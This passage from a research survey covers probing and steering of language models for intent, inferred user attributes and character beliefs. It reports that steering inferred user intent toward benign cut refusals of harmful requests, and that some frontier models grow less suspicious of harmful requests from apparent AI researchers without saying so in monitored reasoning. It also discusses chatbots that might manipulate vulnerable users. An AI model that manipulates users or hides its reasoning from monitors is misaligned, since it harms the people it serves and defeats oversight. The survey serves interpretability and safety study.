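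*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports an even larger drop. The AUROC of its probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed highly predictive words from the prompts.

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so a value below 0.10 means the ranking reversed, and flipping the sign of every score would give an AUROC above 0.90. The remaining text still contained something that correlated with the label, but the probe weighted it in the wrong direction. This could happen if the probe relied on a few strong words and used weaker cues only to correct for them, so that removing the strong words left only the corrections.

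Removing the most telling words from a malicious prompt may make it no longer malicious, so *The Illusion of Intent* also compares malicious and harmless prompts that share vocabulary. Standard probes showed weaknesses on this comparison too. Training a probe on such pairs helped substantially in a small pilot. *Disentangling goal and framing for detecting LLM jailbreaks* similarly uses pairs of prompts that vary what the user asks for separately from how the user presents it.

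All of this concerns malicious intent in prompts that someone else wrote. But a probe for a model's own aim needs the same tests, because persuasive replies also have a typical vocabulary.

### Gathering evidence across a conversation

Probes can draw on more than a few words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect harmful conversations about subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, where experts innocently use the same terms as attackers. Earlier probes gave most weight to the highest-scoring stretch of text. The new probe averages its scores over windows of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest window scores.

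Suppose there are three windows instead of eight. A pharmacology question scores 5 in one window and −4 in the other two, while a veiled request for a weapon scores 2 in all three. Taking the maximum wrongly ranks the pharmacology question as more dangerous, at 5 against 2. Averaging correctly ranks the weapon request as more dangerous, at 2 against −1. He et al. also penalised uneven scores within harmless training conversations. They report a 36% gain in recall over strong earlier probes at a 1% false-positive rate.

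He et al. then fine-tuned a model to understand five ciphers. Without retraining, the probe reached an AUROC of up to 0.989 on enciphered conversations, compared with 0.999 on plain text. Before the fine-tuning, when the model couldn't read the ciphers, the probe scored about 0.6. So the probe isn't responding to spelling. It could still be responding to vocabulary, because a model that has decoded a cipher may represent the same suspicious terms as it would for plain text. They acknowledge that their probe still does worse on harmless professional conversations full of technical terms.

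### Intent that a model encodes but doesn't reliably act on

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) uses a stronger design, which varies what the user wants but keeps the final words of the message the same. In each message, a user shares something they have made and wants either *recognition* or an *evaluation*. Both versions might end by saying that the birdhouse is finished and works now, and only an earlier clause reveals what the user wants. Kwon read the activation just before the model began its reply.

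The earlier clause could still reveal the label, so Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each intent, fitted the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth, rotating through all of them. With this split, a bag-of-words classifier scored 48%, no better than guessing. On Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with 36 layers, the probe scored 74% at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24. With shuffled labels, the best score at the reported layers was 61%. In a version that deliberately let vocabulary reveal the label, the probe scored 100% even at layer 6. Perfect accuracy that early is a warning sign, because the model can have computed little beyond the words by that layer.

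Kwon also tested other explanations:

- **A request.** Users who want an evaluation ask for something ("be blunt"), so the probe might detect that a request is present. When both groups made explicit requests, the probe's best layer scored 96% to 100% in four models, against 69% for bag-of-words.
- **A stated preference.** In another set, users only implied what they wanted, by mentioning that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio. The probe scored 87% to 95% across six models, against 65% for bag-of-words. The higher word baseline makes this result less clean.

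When users stated their preferences, the probe scored 100% in all six models, but the models differed in how well they acted on the information. Qwen2.5-3B respected a wish for recognition 65% of the time and offered unwanted feedback otherwise. Two other models respected it 57% and 60% of the time, and the remaining three between 82% and 93%. The user's intent still affected replies in the three weaker models, though not reliably. They gave feedback 63% to 80% of the time when users wanted an evaluation, and 35% to 43% of the time when users wanted recognition.

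Kwon then steered Qwen2.5-3B towards recognition at layer 30. The share of replies that respected the wish rose from 65% to 82% at half strength and 98% at full strength. As a control, Kwon also steered with 48 random directions of the same length. For each direction, Kwon counted how many more of 24 replies offered feedback when steered towards evaluation than towards recognition. The learned direction gave a difference of 14, and the largest difference from a random one was 13. On Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 16 and 15.

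Steering also suppressed feedback that users had explicitly requested, reducing its rate from about 80% to about 10% in the two Qwen models. This would be expected if the direction represents "this user wants recognition", since Kwon was adding that to every message, but also if the direction simply suppresses feedback. As evidence against the second explanation, Kwon found that the direction was nearly perpendicular to one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it.

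Kwon's probes could also distinguish users who wanted support from users who wanted help, with 71% to 86% accuracy, compared with 57% for bag-of-words. But steering along that direction changed the replies by only 6 in one model and 11 in another, while random directions changed them by as much as 19 and 16. The random control mattered most in this failed experiment, because without it the steering would have looked modestly successful.

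### Why the output can miss what a probe finds

A model's last step partly explains why a probe can read information that doesn't affect the model's answer. The model scores each possible token by multiplying the final activation by that token's list of weights, and the token with the highest score is the most likely to come next. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains that the choice between two answers therefore depends only on the activation's component along the difference between their lists. A probe can read any direction in the activation, including those perpendicular to that difference, which have no effect on the choice.

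In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers looked only at trials in which a model had answered wrongly. In one hard condition, a probe on the last layer still recovered the correct answer in 74% of these trials, 37 times the chance rate.

A result like this doesn't show that the information failed to reach the model's scores. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample. In a simple numerical version, a model always gives answer A a score of 5, and gives answer B a score of 4 when B is correct and 3 when it isn't. So it always answers A, but anyone who can see the scores can always tell which answer is correct.

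### Removing what the probe reads

Researchers can test whether a model uses information by removing it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with a probe for truth. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how much a small change in each would shift the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

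Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Yet the probe-only features changed the probe's score about five times as much as the shared ones did, so a researcher who chose features by their effect on the probe would have picked ones with less effect on the model's answers.

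The changes did not make the model more honest. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, regardless of which answer was correct. The shared features controlled the answer without representing a decision to deceive.

A probe can work in new settings and still read information that the model doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models that process balanced brackets. A probe could read how deeply the brackets were nested, including in sequences unlike the training data, but removing the directions that the probe used had almost no effect on the models' behaviour.

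If removing the information doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may have a second copy that the researchers missed. If behaviour does change, they may have damaged something unrelated. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time, which rules out severe damage but not every subtle kind.

### Directions for reading and directions for steering

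When researchers steer with a probe's own direction and nothing happens, they may conclude that the model doesn't use the information. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give a reason to doubt that. They tested a range of directions in three models:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference of means, Σ measures how activations vary among examples with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. The larger the number λ, the less that variation affects w, and when λ is very large, w points in essentially the same direction as Δμ. A smaller λ turns w away from directions in which examples vary for reasons unrelated to the label.

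An example with two temperatures shows why this helps with reading and can hurt steering. Suppose the first number in an activation is the temperature inside a house, the second is the temperature outside, and the label is whether the heating is on. Heating raises the indoor temperature by 10 degrees.

| | Heating on | Heating off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold day | (10, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Warm day | (25, 15) | (15, 15) |

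The difference of means is (10, 0), so it uses only the indoor temperature. That gives an AUROC of 0.75, because a heated house on a cold day is cooler than an unheated one on a warm day. The direction (1, −1) subtracts the outdoor temperature and separates heated from unheated houses perfectly. But (1, 0) is the better direction to push along for warming the people inside. A push of the same length along (1, −1) warms them only 71% as much and also lowers the outdoor temperature.

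Sadeghi and Becker found this pattern in language models. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. The best reading directions for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the differences of means. But for truthfulness, the best reading direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. The results for sentiment were less clear. The best reading direction steered about as well as the difference of means, and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. Much of that advantage disappeared when the probe and the steering used the same texts.

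They repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best reading directions were. They computed their probes from the formula above rather than training them, so a logistic-regression probe could behave somewhat differently.

Kwon found the opposite. Steering with the difference of means at the probe's best layer failed, while steering with a logistic-regression direction at a later layer worked. Kwon changed the layer and the type of direction together, so either change could explain the improvement. Both studies support trying several directions and layers before treating a failure to steer as evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

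### What successful steering proves

If adding a direction changes a model's behaviour and adding random directions with the same side effects does not, the direction can influence that behaviour. This doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction to produce that behaviour.

Comparison with random directions matters because steering a model in almost any direction changes some behaviours. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards saying "I don't know". On questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, such answers rose by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 for a random direction, so this effect is specific to the direction they chose. Where a model had answered wrongly but had given the right answer in another attempt, steering corrected 3% to 11% of the wrong answers. A random direction corrected 6% to 9%, so these corrections are little evidence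 that steering recovers forgotten facts.

An intervention may have a specific effect through a pathway that the model seldom uses. Removing the information during ordinary conversations helps to check for this, because it tests whether the model was already using it. To show that the model has an aim, the intervention must also target the part of the model that encodes that aim. Changing what a model encodes about a user's attributes can change its replies, but this doesn't show that the model has an aim, because a model without one would also adapt to its user.

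Work on planning suggests a more demanding test. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that information about a story's future may be only anticipation, and that in stronger causal accounts, researchers look for effects on both a future event and the text that prepares for it. In a similar test of the storage-plan chatbot, researchers would alter its forecast of the user's reaction without changing the conversation, then check whether it switches to a story that the new forecast favours.

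The table gives the strongest claim about intent that each kind of evidence can carry.

| Evidence | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| A probe works on new examples from the same dataset | Something in the activations goes with the intent label, possibly just vocabulary |
| It also beats text-only baselines when the wording is matched | The model encodes something about intent beyond the choice of words, though perhaps the intent of a user or a character |
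| It also works in new settings | The same pattern goes with that intent across the settings tested |
| Steering changes behaviour and random directions don't | The direction can produce behaviour that fits the intent |
| Removing the information changes behaviour and random removals don't | The model's behaviour depended on that information in the conversations tested |
| Altering the expected effect on the user changes the model's words as the aim predicts | The model selected its words partly for their effect on the user |

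## What models infer about who the user is

A model needs some picture of a person to predict how a remark will affect them. A story about lost family photos may alarm a new parent but bore a systems administrator. Researchers call this picture the *user model*, meaning whatever the language model encodes about the user, true or not. It can include what the user believes, but the experiments below concern who the user is, such as their age, income and intentions.

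People reveal a lot about who they are without meaning to. *Language Models Model Us* reports that GPT-3.5 could accurately infer demographic facts about essay writers from their text alone. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, give the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro. If the user had mentioned Shibuya Crossing, the model would have inferred a Japanese context.

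### Why a probe's label should be the model's guess

A researcher could train a gender probe on conversations with users whose gender is known, but the model's replies will follow its own guess, which may be wrong. Suppose the model guesses correctly in 80 of 100 conversations. A probe that recovers the guess perfectly then scores only 80% against the users' true genders. A probe that scores 95% must disagree with the model's guess in at least 15 conversations, so it is worse at predicting how the model will treat the user, even though it detects gender better.

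Choi and colleagues therefore use the model's *revealed belief* as the label. They add a question whose answer depends on the attribute, such as where the user can renew a driving licence, and sample the model's replies. A second language model judges which attribute each reply assumes. Any supposed user model must then agree with the revealed belief, and changing it must change the replies to match.

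The question added to elicit a model's guess about the user can influence that guess. When Llama-3.1 was asked for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. For real conversations, the researchers found only two requests that worked for gender: a Wikipedia infobox about the user and an obituary. They kept a conversation only if both pointed to the same gender.

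Asking the model directly about the user is simpler. However, a model may decline to guess someone's gender and still write as if it had guessed. The question may also prompt a guess the model would not otherwise have made. Revealed beliefs have the same problem to some extent.

### Reading and changing four attributes

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built an early working system for reading and steering what LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot, infers about its user. They had a language model write conversations in which the user had a particular age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained linear probes on the chatbot's activations. To read an inference, they appended the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and probed the activation there. They steered the chatbot with the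 probes' weights at several layers.

The dashboard displayed the readings beside the chat and let people change them. Nineteen people tried it. In one case the reading was wrong about the participant but matched the chatbot's behavior, as it should if the probe detects the model's guess about the user. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues later found linear directions for the same four attributes in several open-weight chatbots.

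The dashboard's main reading probes were 94% to 98% accurate. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared them with a text-only baseline. Garg calls the baseline's score the *floor*, and the best score that the full input allows the *ceiling*. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and a probe's score can be rescaled to the part of it that the probe recovers:

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

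If the ceiling is 1, a probe score of 0.96 covers 92% of the gap between floor and ceiling when the floor is 0.5, but only 20% when the floor is 0.95.

For the dashboard's conversations, a classifier that counted short sequences of words and characters scored 0.92 to 0.98. Every reading probe's accuracy was within the classifier's margin of error. This is unsurprising, since the language model had written the conversations to reveal the attributes. Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal user model. The classifier's score dropped to between 0.76 and 0.90 when Garg trained it on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations from Llama-2-Chat, so a probe would have more room to outperform the classifier in a test across different sources.

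The steering results don't have this weakness. Word counts can't explain why a chatbot replies differently to an identical conversation.

### When a user's interests contradict what they said

In a generated conversation, a "female user" may both say she is a woman and mention several stereotypically feminine interests. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) separated the two by using templates to build 14,000 conversations covering age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. The user either stated one of these attributes at the start or gave no such information, then asked for advice about six foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. These topics were either neutral or stereotypical of some group.

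Linear probes were trained only on the opening messages, with "no information" as one possible label, and then applied later in the conversations. On Gemma 2 9B, when the user had never mentioned race, the probe classified them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations after six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from 0% to 24.6%.

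The models rarely stated such guesses when the user asked directly about their own age, gender, race or status; no more than 2% of replies named the stereotyped group. Indirect requests revealed more. For example, when the user asked for a story about themselves at a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Stereotypes could also outweigh what users had said about themselves. When topics clashed with stereotypes of a user's stated gender, the probe on Llama gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Steering towards the stated group largely corrected this. By the end of the conversation, the stated group was the most probable answer in more than 77% of cases for every group.

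Steering towards "no information" made the stereotyped group a less likely answer for some attributes, but replies to indirect requests generally mentioned that group even more often. The "no information" label may have captured the features of a bare greeting rather than a state in which the model has inferred nothing about the user. Other readings also became odd as conversations grew longer, with the probes for Gemma and Llama tending to classify users as children after neutral topics. The percentages above are therefore better evidence that stereotypes change the user model than of the size of the change.

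### A decoder that answers questions

Each attribute needs its own linear probe. Choi and colleagues instead trained an activation oracle, which they call a *decoder*, to answer questions about many attributes. The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. They insert that model's activations into the decoder in place of a row of dummy tokens, then add a question, such as what the model believes the user's employment status is.

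To train the decoder, they created SynthSys, a collection of prompts covering 80 kinds of user attribute. Each example pairs a system prompt, the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation, with a user's question. For example, the system prompt might reveal that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat. They kept an example only if the model's reply reflected the attribute, which left 78,964 examples for Llama-3.1-8B and 109,514 for the 70B version. They gave the decoder activations only from the user's question so that it couldn't copy the attribute from the system prompt. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), which reuses the data, describes the labels as noisy evidence of the model's internal state.

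They also tested the decoder on PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had filled in a survey about themselves. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder correctly identified the user's gender in 61% of cases, compared with 56% when they asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief in 73% of cases, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' true genders. One would expect these results if the decoder recovers the model's guesses and some of those guesses are wrong.

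On the 70B model, the decoder identified the user's true gender 47% of the time. Asking the model directly was less accurate, at 26% for open questions and 6% for multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable.

The researchers steered the model by adjusting its activations until a decoder gave a chosen answer. This changed the model's behaviour when the decoder read every layer, but mostly did not when it read a single middle layer. The two decoders were about equally accurate, so the researchers could not have used accuracy to predict which one could steer the model.

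### Belief self-distillation

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) make steering part of the training in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They look for a short list of numbers that contains the model's guesses about a user and also produces those guesses when added to a model that has never seen the conversation.

The researchers first ask the model several multiple-choice questions about each user attribute in each conversation. They vary the wording and rotate the order of the options, then average the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. The result might be 80% for a benign user and 20% for an adversarial one.

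They then run two copies of the model with all weights frozen. The *teacher* reads the conversation. The *student* reads only the multiple-choice question. A *read map* A compresses the teacher's activation at the last token from 4,096 numbers to 128:

v = A h(teacher)

This list v is the *user vector*. A *write map* B expands it to 4,096 numbers again and adds it to the student's activation at the same layer:

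h′(student) = h(student) + Bv

Training changes only A and B, so that the student's answers match the guesses. The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = Σ p ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability the model gave an answer when it had the conversation, q is the student's probability for the same answer, and the sum runs over all answers. If the model gives "benign" 80% and the student gives it 50%, the penalty is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the student gives it 20%, the penalty is about 0.83. A perfect match gives zero. Since the student is never given the conversation, everything it predicts correctly about this particular user must come through the 128 numbers.

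The data consisted of about 58,000 conversations. Around 27,000 were real chats from WildChat, and 31,000 were adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, which supplied examples of hostile and deceitful users. The 13 user attributes included gender, continent, income, intent, emotional state, trust in AI and interest in finding the truth. Holmov and colleagues trained separate maps for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

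*Macro-F1* measures how well a probe reads an attribute. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct. Macro-F1 averages F1 over all the values of an attribute, so that rare values count as much as common ones. On Llama, compressing the full activation into the user vector lost little of what a linear probe could read. Linear probes reached a macro-F1 of 0.70 from the full activation and 0.67 from the user vector, compared with 0.32 from random vectors.

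To steer the model, they took the difference between the average user vectors for two values, such as male and female, and wrote it into the model through B. They then repeated the multiple-choice questions. The table shows the share of answers that flipped at each method's best steering strength.

| Model | User vector | Raw activations | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
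| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The user vector has an advantage in this comparison because training had already optimised B to change answers to this kind of question, while the direction from raw activations was just a difference of means. When Holmov and colleagues replaced B with a random map, steering got worse for 85 of 86 pairs of values on Llama. This confirms that B had learned where to write, but not that the model normally uses the same place. They also give examples of steering changing a story's protagonist and the film recommended, but report no success rate for these.

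Edits also spilled over into other attributes. On Llama, they flipped 78% of answers about the target attribute and 37% of answers about the other twelve. Some of this spillover could come from the model's own associations, such as the one between education and income, and some could come from imprecise steering. Either way, if a researcher edits the model's representation of the user to "sad" and the advice changes, the cause might be that the edit also changed the user's inferred income.

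When a conversation reveals little about the user, the vectors stay near a common average. The probes decode this average as a default user who is a male, middle-income, apolitical European, is emotionally neutral, and has benign intent. They assign high confidence only to the benign intent, and Holmov and colleagues think the mix of conversations probably shaped the other traits.

### Stated cues and ordinary conversations

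Researchers often simulate a user by adding a sentence about them to a prompt. Holmov and colleagues tested whether probes trained on such prompts work on natural conversations. They wrote 15,000 messages such as "Hi! I don't have much money", each followed by an unrelated task, and trained probes to predict the stated attributes. On Llama, these probes reached a macro-F1 of 0.99 on new messages of the same kind, but only 0.43 on their collection of natural conversations, where guessing gives about 0.34. Scores dropped in the same way on the other two models. Probes trained on the model's guesses in natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the messages with stated attributes.

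So a probe that detects a user saying they are poor may not detect a model treating someone as poor. The size of the drop is harder to interpret. All the messages followed one template, with only 100 different tasks, and probes trained on such narrow data often fail on other data. The labels also changed, from what the user had stated to what the model guessed. And the probes were a reconstruction of Neplenbroek and colleagues' approach, with different attributes and data.

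For work on manipulation, the practical risk is that a probe will miss vulnerable users. A probe trained on messages in which people say they are lonely might work almost perfectly on similar messages, but miss a user who the model infers is lonely because they write at three in the morning about nothing in particular.

### The inferred user and refusal

In the experiments so far, the user model mostly affects which guesses appear in a reply, but it can also affect whether the model helps at all. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 13B chat 100 requests for harmful material, which another model had reworded to sound less blatant. They made steering vectors for traits such as altruism and selfishness from the model's activations as it answered yes-or-no questions in the user's voice.

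Without steering, the model answered or showed willingness to answer 39% of the requests. Subtracting the vector for a selfish user raised this to 52%, a relative increase of about 35%. Subtracting a vector for refusal itself increased the rate by only 7.7%. Among favourable user traits stated in the prompt, only curiosity significantly raised the response rate. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the model discounts users' claims about their own virtues.

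Holmov and colleagues found that a user vector's position along their direction from adversarial to benign intent predicted Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on 390 prompts with an AUROC of 0.94. This result alone is weak evidence that the user model affects refusal, because a harmful request suggests a harmful user and would also cause a refusal by itself.

The steering experiment keeps the request fixed. They used StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and changed only the inferred intent.

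| Steering | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Intent, adversarial to benign | 62% |
| Gender, female to male | 87% |
| Random directions | 87% |

Any push of this size lowered refusal by about 11 percentage points. The push towards benign intent lowered it by a further 25 points. Refusal remained common, so inferred intent is at most one of several influences on it.

The model may have interpreted the request differently even though the wording stayed the same. In the training data, users whom the model took to be adversarial presumably also tended to make harmful requests. The difference between the averages could therefore encode whether the request is harmless as well as whether the user means well. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues examined how their model represented dangerous requests, they similarly found that some user personas led it to interpret the requests more charitably.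 To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare users who make an identical request after different earlier messages, and check whether an edit that changes how the model interprets the user also changes how it interprets the request, and vice versa.

"Intent" may also be too specific a name for the direction. In all three models, the directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly style had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. Each model may be placing users on a single scale from hostile to easygoing.

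Newer and larger models also behave differently with different users. *User awareness in frontier models*, from the research group Transluce, reports that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher. They rarely mention this in their written reasoning, so anyone monitoring only that reasoning would usually miss it.

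### Help and manipulation both need a user model

To exploit a particular person's weaknesses, a chatbot has to encode something about that person. It also has to do this to explain a diagnosis to a frightened patient or choose a first programming exercise. Choi and colleagues note that the same inferences can lead a model to give advice suited to a user's age and culture, or to give a novice wrong coding advice.

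Finding that a chatbot has a user model is almost no evidence that it has a manipulative aim. Suppose that one chatbot in 100 has such an aim, and that all of those and 95% of the others encode the user's age and income. Finding that a chatbot encodes them would raise the chance that it is manipulative from 1% to about 1.05%. Finding no user model wouldn't rule out a manipulative aim either, since some manipulation works on almost anyone.

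An honest chatbot also adapts its replies to its user. Choi and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that personalisation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. A novice would approve of a slower explanation, but not of the model writing faulty code because the novice was unlikely to check it.

It would be more telling if an inferred vulnerability changed *which claims* the model makes. Suppose a researcher holds the conversation with the chatbot that sells a storage plan fixed, and writes "anxious" into its user model. If the chatbot becomes gentler, that is ordinary tact. If it starts to claim that the free plan often loses files, and does not tell calm users this, something is wrong, because the free plan's reliability does not depend on who is asking. A chatbot that makes only true statements but gives anxious users the frightening ones is harder to judge.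 Whether those users would endorse this depends on what the chatbot leaves out.

The experiment would need the controls from the refusal study (random directions and an unrelated attribute such as gender) and a chatbot with nothing to sell. If that chatbot also warned anxious users about lost files, the model might just associate anxiety with warnings. If only the sales chatbot did so, the sales objective would more likely be the reason, and the researcher could test whether the warning depends on the model's prediction that it will persuade the user. The experiment would not show how a model might learn to single out susceptible users during training.

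Holmov and colleagues already have some of the tools. Trust in AI is one of their 13 attributes, and steering flipped it in at least 86% of tests in each model. But the behaviour they measured was refusal, not which claims the models made in ordinary advice or whether those claims were true. Trust also overlaps with benign intent, which would make a result hard to interpret. A model steered towards "trusting" might drop a warning because it now represents the user as unlikely to notice the omission, or as unlikely to be planning any harm.

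## What models register about the user's beliefs

Anxiety is an *attribute* of a user, while "The free plan will lose my photos" is a *belief*, which can be wrong. A model that represents a user's belief has to distinguish what the user thinks from what is true. A probe meant to detect beliefs may instead detect only the facts, a failure that a probe for age can't have. People are right about most ordinary things, so such a probe would still usually give the correct answer about what someone believes.

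### The false-belief task

Psychologists test whether someone can distinguish another person's beliefs from the facts by using stories in which a character misses an event. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retells one in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while Maxi is away. A child who expects Maxi to look in the green cupboard has relied on the chocolate's actual location instead of Maxi's belief about it.

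*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many of 40 newly written tasks of this kind as six-year-olds do. GPT-3.5 was less reliable. It could pass a task about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", but fail to recognise that a character would see the popcorn if the bag was transparent. Frontier models now match people on many such tests, but a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it.

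Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for characters' beliefs in the activations of Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Each version ends with a statement about the milk. The statement has one label for whether it is true according to Noor and another for whether it is true according to an all-knowing observer.

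| Noor sees the swap | Statement: the pitcher contains | True according to Noor | True according to the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | oat milk | no | no |
| no | almond milk | no | yes |
| no | oat milk | yes | no |

In the first two rows, a probe for Noor's belief and a probe for the facts would give the same answers. Across all four rows, a probe that reads only the facts is right about her belief half the time. Her belief depends on both whether she saw the swap and whether the statement fits the facts, and no weighted sum of those two cues gets more than three of the four rows right.

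Zhu and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each *attention head*, one of the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The probes recovered the observer's view from many heads. For the character's belief, most probes did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers scored above 80%. Adding up the two cues can give only 75%, so the model has probably combined them by those layers.

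They then trained a probe to distinguish all four rows and steered the model along the probe's direction for the last row, where the character is mistaken. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly when the character's belief was true, when it was false, and in both versions of the same scenario.

| Model and steering | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
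| Mistral-7B, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B, "character is mistaken" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B, "character is mistaken" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering made Mistral better at telling the two versions apart, but mostly didn't help DeepSeek. The share of scenarios in which DeepSeek got *only* the false-belief version right rose from 10% to 36%, so steering seems to have pushed it towards answering that the character was mistaken, whether or not this was true. Steering along the direction from the probe for the character's belief alone changed little in either model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the signal for the facts overpowered it.

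Steering Mistral along the direction found with the belief questions also raised its false-belief accuracy on questions about what the character would do next, from 30% to 40%.

Later work supports the probing result but finds it fragile. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that the protagonist's belief can also be decoded from many attention heads in a video-language model. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, representations of other people's beliefs improve with model size and instruction tuning but shift with changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter. Representations of an all-knowing observer's view are more stable.

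### How a model looks up a character's belief

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond single directions and traces the steps Llama-3-70B takes to answer questions about what characters believe. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

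The model gives each character, container and drink an internal label for its place in the order, first or second, and uses the labels much as a library uses shelf marks:

1. In layers 20 to 34, "Carla" and "cup" carry the labels "second character" and "second container".
2. In layers 33 to 38, the word "coffee" carries copies of those two labels next to its own, "second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their labels also reach the last token. The model matches them against the copies stored at "coffee" and retrieves the label "second drink", but not yet the word.
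4. The last token holds that label from layer 34 to layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses it to fetch the word "coffee".

The evidence comes from *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In Prakash and colleagues' original story, the answer was "coffee" and the first drink mentioned was beer. They wrote a second story with new drinks and the order of the characters and containers reversed, so that the answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the last token's activation from the second story's run into the original's. Copying it from a layer after 56 changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "tea", while copying it from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer". This is hard to explain unless the activation carried the label "first drink" and the model then looked up that drink in the original story.

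So far, though, the model could answer by tracking who did what, without any notion of belief, because Carla believes the cup holds what she put in it. A second set of stories adds sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", so tracking who did what is no longer enough. The model forms a label for the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23, and later tokens use that label in layers 24 to 31 to fetch information about the character being watched. When Prakash and colleagues patched in activations from a story where one character could see the other, the answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink. The stories have only two characters, so they can't establish exactly what the model fetches in this step.

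Each experiment used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly, so the results explain only its correct answers. Prakash and colleagues also report the mechanism in two other models and in the story collection that includes Noor's.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) gives a related account, in which a model stores a value, such as what is in the pitcher, in one shared place and separates belief from reality by how it routes information. If that is right, a probe on the shared place might recover "almond milk" without showing whether the pitcher contains almond milk or someone only believes it does.

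### From characters to the live user

In all of these experiments, the model reads a story that states which characters saw what, followed by a question about it. Real users rarely say what they have missed, and the model may be able to write a good reply without working it out. The experiments show that some models can represent a character's false belief, but not that they do the same for the person they are talking to.

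There is less evidence on live users. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) probed flight-recommendation models for their running estimate of the user's preferences. But a preference is an attribute of the user rather than a belief, and the paper says its probes can't show whether the estimate affects the models' predictions.

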